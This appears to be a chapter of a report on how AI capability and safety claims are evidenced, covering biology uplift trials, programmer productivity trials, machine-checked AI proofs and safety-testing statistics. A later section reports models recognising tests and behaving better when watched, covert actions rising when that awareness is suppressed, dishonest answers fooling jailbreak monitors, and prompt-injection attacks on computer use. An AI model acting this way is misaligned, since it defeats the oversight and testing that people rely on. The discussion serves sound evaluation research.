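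Hospitals also care about the 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload. A test on stored mammograms can estimate such a reduction, but only a trial can show whether radiologists who read less still find the cancers.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can study a similar question about a general-purpose model with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked only with harmless materials.

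Researchers first decide whom the result should apply to. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. All received four hours of training in using language models, so that the result would depend less on who already knew how to write a good prompt.

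An independent statistician then used random numbers from a public US government service to assign 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The team had registered in advance when it would draw the numbers, so nobody could redraw until the groups looked favourable.

The comparison condition determines what "uplift" means, because a model would look far more useful against no help than against a search engine. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The model group had the same websites, plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Four people in the internet group later admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

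Researchers also have to fix the main outcome before they see the results. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no help from staff. They submitted samples under code names, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

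Finally, the team analyses each person as part of the group they were randomly assigned to. Hong and colleagues included the 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. Without this rule, a group could look better just because its weakest members had left.

The researchers changed some details after registering the trial. They lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because the supplies given to participants limited how much anyone could make. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, and the registration lets readers see them.

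### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may still have made a difference. The interval runs from a fall of three quarters in the completion rate to more than a doubling. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's.

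The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, which required about 75 people per group. If models had raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

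The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the difference in cell-growing success rates just missed statistical significance, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

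Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit, apparently by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent.

The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. It makes a very large benefit from these language models unlikely for novices like these, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

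Language models helped novices far more with problems solved on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours for biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two results are compatible because solving a problem on a computer doesn't require manual skill or trained observation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

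This difference affects what developers can claim. Anthropic's report-writing exercise with Mythos 5.2 was also desk work. A control group would have replaced the graders' estimates with a measurement, but the result would still have covered only report writing.

The laboratory trial is easier to check than most system cards because the team published its plan and analysis code. But the developers' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several developers helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Outsiders would struggle to run such a trial without the developers, since customers normally can't switch off a model's safety classifiers.

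### Programmers with and without AI

METR has used randomised trials to test whether AI makes programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. Each programmer therefore worked under both conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in skill.

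They had to list the jobs before the coin toss. With AI, a programmer may write longer code or split one job into several, so a count of lines or finished jobs could rise even if no more useful work got done. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in time on jobs that were already fixed:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Beforehand they had predicted AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40 per cent.

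Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools (mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet). They did not claim that later models would slow anyone down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning programmers' time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, the cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

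Some people refused to take part in METR's trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than the measured one.

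MASAI did not have this problem, because women at a screening don't notice whether software has sorted their mammograms, whereas programmers notice when they have to work without AI. Researchers could require a fixed set of jobs, but these would be less like real work. They could also assign each programmer to one condition for the whole trial, but then even more programmers might refuse, and the trial would need more people.

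METR released the data from its second trial so outsiders could analyse it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on jobs where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This gives some support to METR's explanation, though no analysis can recover the jobs that programmers never submitted.

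Surveying people costs much less than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to produce things, such as an elaborate dashboard, that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the time. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

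AI developers have used such surveys to support claims about their own productivity. According to METR, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its Mythos card used a Slack poll of 130. Given Becker and colleagues' result, such figures are weak evidence of how much faster a company is working.

### When the model is out of date

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. The laboratory work was 15 months old when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. MASAI took longer, and more than three years passed between the last enrolment and the main result. Rokach notes that medical AI systems are also "moving targets", because vendors update and retrain them. But a hospital can ask for the version that a trial tested, whereas users of a frontier model have usually switched to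 a newer one by the time the results appear.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials and acknowledges that AI changes faster than researchers can usually run them. Among other things, it recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, the latter only four days before the trial ended. That made the trial more like real life, where people switch to the newest model, but the result can't be attributed to any one model.

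The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, with blanks for the people, the AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, the completed template would read roughly: among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate of three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. A developer that cites the trial as evidence about its 2026 model would have to explain why results from mid-2025 models apply to it.

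Another recommendation in the guidelines, to require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 before making a new claim about an effect, fits safety questions less well. The stricter threshold guards against false alarms, but when studying a possible weapons risk, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. It would also raise the number of people needed to detect a doubling in Hong and colleagues' trial from about 350 to about 600 per group, and a larger trial takes longer to finish.

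Academic papers often omit the explanation that the template requires. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts in their "Frontier Lag" audit draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They also found that the median gap between the tested models and the best available one was growing by about 4 points a year on Epoch's capability index. Part of the gap comes from testing old models, and part comes from testing a cheaper model when its maker already sold a better one, a choice researchers can avoid without working any faster.

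Gringras and Salahshoor add that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". An old result may still hold, depending partly on what the result was. If novices do much better with an old model, they will probably do at least as well with a stronger one, unless the new one refuses more requests. If an old model made little difference, that is much weaker evidence about its successors. Developers who want to show that a model is harmless need the second kind of result, which goes out of date faster.

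The reasons for failure may stay relevant longer than the success rates. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA-assembly task, errors that a better model could fix. It is less clear that better text would teach someone to keep cells alive and uncontaminated, though companies may find other ways to teach this, such as guidance through a camera.

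Hong and colleagues kept the participants' chat logs, so researchers could check the first point cheaply by putting the same questions to a newer model and having experts mark the answers. If the answers were no better, researchers would have little reason to expect more uplift on that task from the same questions. If they were much better, the old result would no longer be reassuring, and a new trial would be worth its cost. The check can't show how novices would use the better answers or what they would have asked next.

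A new trial could also include a group that uses the old model. If that group did about as well as earlier users of that model, researchers could be more confident that a higher success rate with the new model came from the model rather than easier tasks or more experienced users. The developer would have to keep the old model available.

A trial would still take too long to finish before a launch. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the laboratory work alone took Hong and colleagues eight weeks. A standing trial could reduce the delay by recruiting a new group every few months and giving it the same tasks with the current models. Researchers would not have to design each trial from scratch, and they could use the internet-only groups to check whether novices were improving for other reasons. Those groups may become harder to recruit if biology students grow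 as reluctant to work without AI as METR's programmers are.

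## Results that can be checked without the model

By the time researchers publish a trial, the developer may have withdrawn the model they tested. If a model writes a mathematical proof, however, anyone can still check the proof after the developer withdraws the model.

Diagnostic software rarely produces results that can be checked without the model. Unlike a complete proof, which contains all the evidence a checker needs, an alert about a mammogram contains nothing that shows whether the woman has cancer.

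### How a machine checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author enters a formal statement of the theorem, then a proof in which each step applies a rule or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People checking the result have to trust the kernel but not the author, whether that is a professor or a language model.

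The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor can be negative there. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a faulty proof that uses (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. The proof assistant Lean would reject that step because the two expressions are not equal. At x = 0, for instance, the original equals 1 and the faulty one equals −1.

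Someone checking a Lean release has three jobs:

1. Run Lean on the code, using the versions of Lean and its libraries that the author used.
2. Look for gaps and extra assumptions. The keyword "sorry" lets an author skip part of a proof, and an author who added the theorem itself as an axiom could prove it in one line.
3. Read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and decide whether it says what the headline says.

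No software can settle the last of these. Suppose someone had stated the claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 in Lean with x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so the claim would be trivially true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and that person could announce a theorem about all numbers from −1 upwards. Famous problems rest on long chains of definitions, where a slip like this is much harder to see.

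Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without using the model that helped find it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has read all of it. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* stated that no outsider had yet reported checking the statement, apparently overlooking the certificate.

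### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that they do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a spinning vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed grows without limit. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

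Clay's official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one of them would earn the prize. Two ask for a proof that smooth motion always lasts, and two ask for an example in which it breaks down. The breakdown versions allow an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's example uses one, so the company solved the problem as Clay posed it. But someone who read only that AI had solved Navier–Stokes might think smooth motion can break down without an outside force, which OpenAI did not prove.

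Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge claimed that result for the case with no outside force in a 79-page paper on 20 November. They had not released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so outsiders could not yet fully verify the paper.

Outsiders mostly think OpenAI's theorem is correct. Three days after the announcement, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled", though it won't consider a solution for the prize until the work has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. But the written proof is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it.

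The Lean code contains a different argument from the written proof, so the code passing Lean's check doesn't establish that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues found one step where the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. At another step, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

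AI systems can easily produce Lean proofs that don't match the arguments they were asked to translate. A system can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another proof. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of their faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

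Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so specialists can still compare a single paper with its code, as the team did, though it found the work very slow.

Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code therefore only slightly weakens the claim that AI solved the problem. It matters more to mathematicians who want to build on the paper's intermediate results, because Lean may never have checked them in that form.

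### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a machine-checked proof and about 216 do not.

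OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*).

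Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure includes only problems that someone had noticed, some of them minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

Checking those by hand will be slow. One mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Others were more impressed. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better.

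A true result can have a faulty proof. OpenAI claimed, among other things, that a function central to the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a certain region. The hypothesis implies this, so if Alpöge's proof is correct, OpenAI's claim is true, but the argument in OpenAI's manuscript could still be wrong.

OpenAI has been less open about a later result. On 26 October, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, a reasonable precaution after the October withdrawals. Until then, outsiders cannot check the result, just as they cannot check a score on an unpublished benchmark.

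### How many problems, and at what cost

OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems to produce the October results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model's success rate can't be found by dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems, which gives about 9 per cent, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, a family can contain several results, and some of the proofs may be wrong.

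Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model chose some of its problems, it may have favoured ones it could solve.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then see what kinds of problem the model can't solve, and whether it failed on easier versions of those it solved. At least OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. In August, it had published ten results by an internal version of Astra and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

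The October results have a similar gap in their reported computation. OpenAI says the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts took as long, 4,000 of them would take 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. Failed attempts may have been shorter or longer, so this is only a rough guide to how much computation OpenAI's figure could leave out.

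Results on Epoch's set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems are clearer evidence of capability, because the developer didn't choose the problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, about 3 per cent, within a fixed budget. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000.

Epoch's total comes to over $44,000 per solved problem, compared with less than $2,000 for OpenAI's August results. The problems were different, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong. Epoch's total also includes the problems that Astra failed to solve, while OpenAI's figure covers only successes. For someone with a similar budget, the rate of 2 in 68 is the better guide to what to expect, though all five solutions are evidence of what the model can do.

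### How much help, and whether it would work again

OpenAI's staff did a lot to guide the Navier–Stokes work. They gave separate groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They then used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model.

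The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work cost much more than those times suggest. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while solving the problem. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars. The result shows what the model could do with this much computation and expert direction, and a customer could expect less from a single prompt.

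The October manuscripts are better evidence of what the model can do alone. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, along with the model and the computation used. A prompt can contain anything from the bare problem to a detailed plan for solving it, so readers can't tell how much help the agent had.

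Outsiders can't check whether an unreleased model can repeat these results. Even after a release, solving the same problems again would prove little, because the answers are now online. A better test would use new unsolved problems chosen by someone outside the company, with a fixed budget and no human hints. Running the test several times would show how often the model succeeds, and each solution could still come with a Lean proof.

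### Who deserves the credit

The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof is valid but not that it is new, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. OpenAI presented its ten August results as the first progress in at least a decade on the problems they addressed, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

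The dispute over Navier–Stokes is more serious. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working for about a year with a method that Buckmaster credits to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In August, they used it to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning of their work, and he has questioned whether the company used drafts they kept in Codex.

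OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's prize problems, and later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force, which its own Euler result does not include.

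On 8 September, OpenAI also wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Hindustan Times reports that the company has since investigated and ruled out any effect on its system from what Buckmaster typed into Codex, even through training. Even if both proofs are flawless, that wouldn't settle whether the data had an effect. An investigator would need OpenAI's training data and access logs to determine that, and so far only the company has reported looking.

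The rumour may have helped, because a team has more reason to spend millions on a problem if it hears that someone has solved it. In a post that Willison quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off such an effort. Less sharing would also make it harder to work out who had an idea first.

Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis is unusually frank about who did what. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. Readers still have only his word for this, but he has less reason than most to overstate Claude's independence when his own credit is at stake. (He does work for the company that makes it.)

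Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, but other researchers can repeat an experiment without the model that suggested it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Other laboratories can test whether the system works as described. But a Copenhagen group says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times.

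Both accounts could be true, since a model can contribute usefully to a discovery that people had nearly completed. Repeating the experiment would not show how much the model contributed, but dated laboratory notes and the conversations with Claude could show what the researchers already knew and what the model added.

A checked output proves that a result exists. A developer that also claims a success rate must report every attempt, and one that claims credit for the discovery must show which parts came from its model and which came from people.

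## Claims that a model is safe

One valid proof from a model shows that it can prove a theorem, even if its first hundred attempts failed, but no single output can show that a model is unable to do something. When a model fails to help with a weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool it needed.

A developer can support a capability claim with one method that gets the result, but a claim of inability covers every method anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of yet. Testers therefore have to put real effort into elicitation. They remove filters and refusal training, provide tools and computation, and try many prompts.

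A small change in method can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 by changing how the harness handled the model's memory. Someone who had cited the first score as evidence that Sol couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong about the model because of a fault in the test. One useful check is to double the computation. If the score still rises, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

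Testing a claim that a model *will not* do something is a different problem, because the model may be able to do it and testers have to estimate how often it would.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

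(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A product that received a million requests a day like those tested could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Testers would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

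Suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in them for that reason. Only the other 300 tests measure its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises to 1 per cent. If the model recognises a share r of n tests, the bound is 3/((1 − r)n).

| Share of 3,000 tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 6.5% | 2,805 | 0.11% |
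| 16% | 2,520 | 0.12% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |

The second and third rows use rates measured by Anthropic and discussed below. The bound hardly changes at those rates, which is reassuring if the measurements are right.

But the formula assumes that the model is no more likely to recognise a scenario as a test if that scenario would prompt it to misbehave. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 scenarios would prompt misbehaviour if the model took them for real use, but it recognises exactly those 30 as tests. It would pass every test while recognising only 1 per cent of them. If real use contained the same mix of situations, it would fail 1 per cent of the time, ten times the apparent bound. This is a realistic worry because the scenarios most likely to prompt misbehaviour are often the most contrived, which makes them easier to recognise.

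The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single-message requests in a test about elections, which gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. When another AI model played a user who kept trying over several messages, Haiku behaved appropriately throughout in 99 per cent of conversations through the API and 98 per cent on Anthropic's website. The bound evidently doesn't cover persistent users.

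Repeated tests may not be independent. In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, 2 of 2,800 attacks (0.07 per cent) succeeded. The test made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and the two successes came from different scenarios. The low rate per attempt is accurate, but a customer would also want to know that one scenario in seven had a weakness. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

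Finally, someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. Such a monitor can therefore miscount failures no matter how many tests are run.

### Evidence that models notice tests

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the report also concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder.

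Apollo and OpenAI's experiment on o3 is still among the clearest measurements because the researchers changed the model's reasoning about being tested and observed the effect. Without that reasoning, o3 took covert actions about 1.8 times as often. If the same factor applied to 3,000 clean tests, the bound would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent, much less than in the 90 per cent example. However, that factor comes from one older model and one kind of behaviour, and the researchers removed only the awareness that o3 had put into words.

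Later models seem to mention less often that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than Opus 4.5 when Anthropic tested it in early 2026. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's explanation that this improvement was hard to interpret, because other analysis suggested the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. thezvi expects later Opus models to get better at noticing tests and to mention it less. A drop in how often models mention being tested may therefore be a bad sign.

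Anthropic has looked for unstated awareness inside its models. The 6.5 per cent rate in the table above comes from Claude Mythos Preview's internal states. Apollo Research adds that Anthropic later used natural-language autoencoders, which produce written explanations of internal states. These explanations showed signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never stated it. The two figures come from different methods, so they don't show that awareness has grown.

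Anthropic also suppressed internal representations linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. This agrees with the o3 result. It is also better evidence that test awareness affects behaviour than a count of how often a model suspects a test, because a model can notice a test without acting differently. But suppressing part of a network may disturb other behaviour too, so reduced test awareness may not explain all of the increase.

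Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond them. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that awareness of being tested wasn't distorting Opus 4.6's results much yet. The measurements so far seem to fit this more moderate view, but the most informative ones come from the developers' own tools.

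### What a responsive test-taker does to the medical remedies

A mammogram classifier can't respond to being tested, though its developer can tune it to a test. Medical trials involve people who may respond to being studied, so they often use blinding, which keeps participants from knowing which treatment they received. Testers of frontier models can try something similar by building tests from ordinary work, as OpenAI did in its simulation of internal coding tasks, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But testers can't be sure they have removed every clue, and a test made only of ordinary tasks may contain few chances to do serious harm.

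Most of the other remedies are weaker against a model that can detect tests. An outsider with the developer's code, prompts and checkpoint could reproduce a perfect safety score and learn only that the model behaves well in that test. Running the released model on the outsider's own cases has the same weakness unless those cases look more like real use. Keeping questions secret prevents training on them, but a model can still detect that an unfamiliar question is a test. Registration makes the developer publish the result, but the result may still be misleading.

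Randomised trials do somewhat better because participants write their own requests over days or weeks. If the model held back, the trial would still underestimate the uplift. Machine-checked proofs don't have this problem because a model can't fake a valid proof, even if it can hide an ability. But they are of little use for showing what a model will never do.

Controlled access matters more for safety claims because it lets approved investigators edit the model's reasoning or examine its internal states. In the mammogram dispute, investigators mainly needed access to check the developer's work. With a frontier model, they may also need it to find out whether the model behaved normally during the test.

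### The CB-2 finding for Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it concluded that the model had reached CB-1, which covers known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones. The CB-2 decision depended mainly on whether the model could substitute for scarce human expertise.

Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards in its products, which is the right choice for measuring ability. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Expert red-teamers also found that Opus 5.5 still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

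These weaknesses are relevant in different ways. A lack of new ideas is directly relevant to work that nobody has done before. The effect of unnoticed errors depends on the user, since a team with some expertise would catch more of them. Reliance on abstracts may come from the model or from the conditions of the exercise, and a checker would need the transcripts to tell which.

Anthropic's conclusion also depends on a series of comparisons with earlier models. In June, Anthropic called the decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 after finding that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The table lists further comparisons in the series.

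| Release (2026) | Model | Why Anthropic placed it below CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 | A judgement that Anthropic considered less clear than earlier ones |
| July | Opus 5 | No more risk than Mythos 5 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Modest gains on automated tests, but experts still found significant weaknesses |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Similar to Mythos 5.1, with the same weaknesses |
| September | Sonnet 5.5 | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
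| October | Haiku 5.5 | Estimated to be well below Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, using automated tests only |

Comparing a new model with an old one is reasonable, particularly when the new one is weaker. But if the judgement on Mythos 5 was wrong, the later ones may be wrong too. Small gains can also add up. If each of the three models after Mythos 5 were 5 per cent more useful to a weapons team than the one before, Opus 5.5 would be about 16 per cent more useful than Mythos 5. The red-team exercises on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 reduce this risk because experts examined those models directly.

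A claim that a model is safe also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an update to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous report. Anyone who relies on the whole series of reports has to check that a model judged under the old wording would also pass under the new one.

Anthropic has treated doubt differently at the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. In 2025, it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give the kind of help that called for them. It likewise treats recent models as having reached CB-1 because it can't confidently say they haven't. But it concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 while acknowledging considerable doubt.

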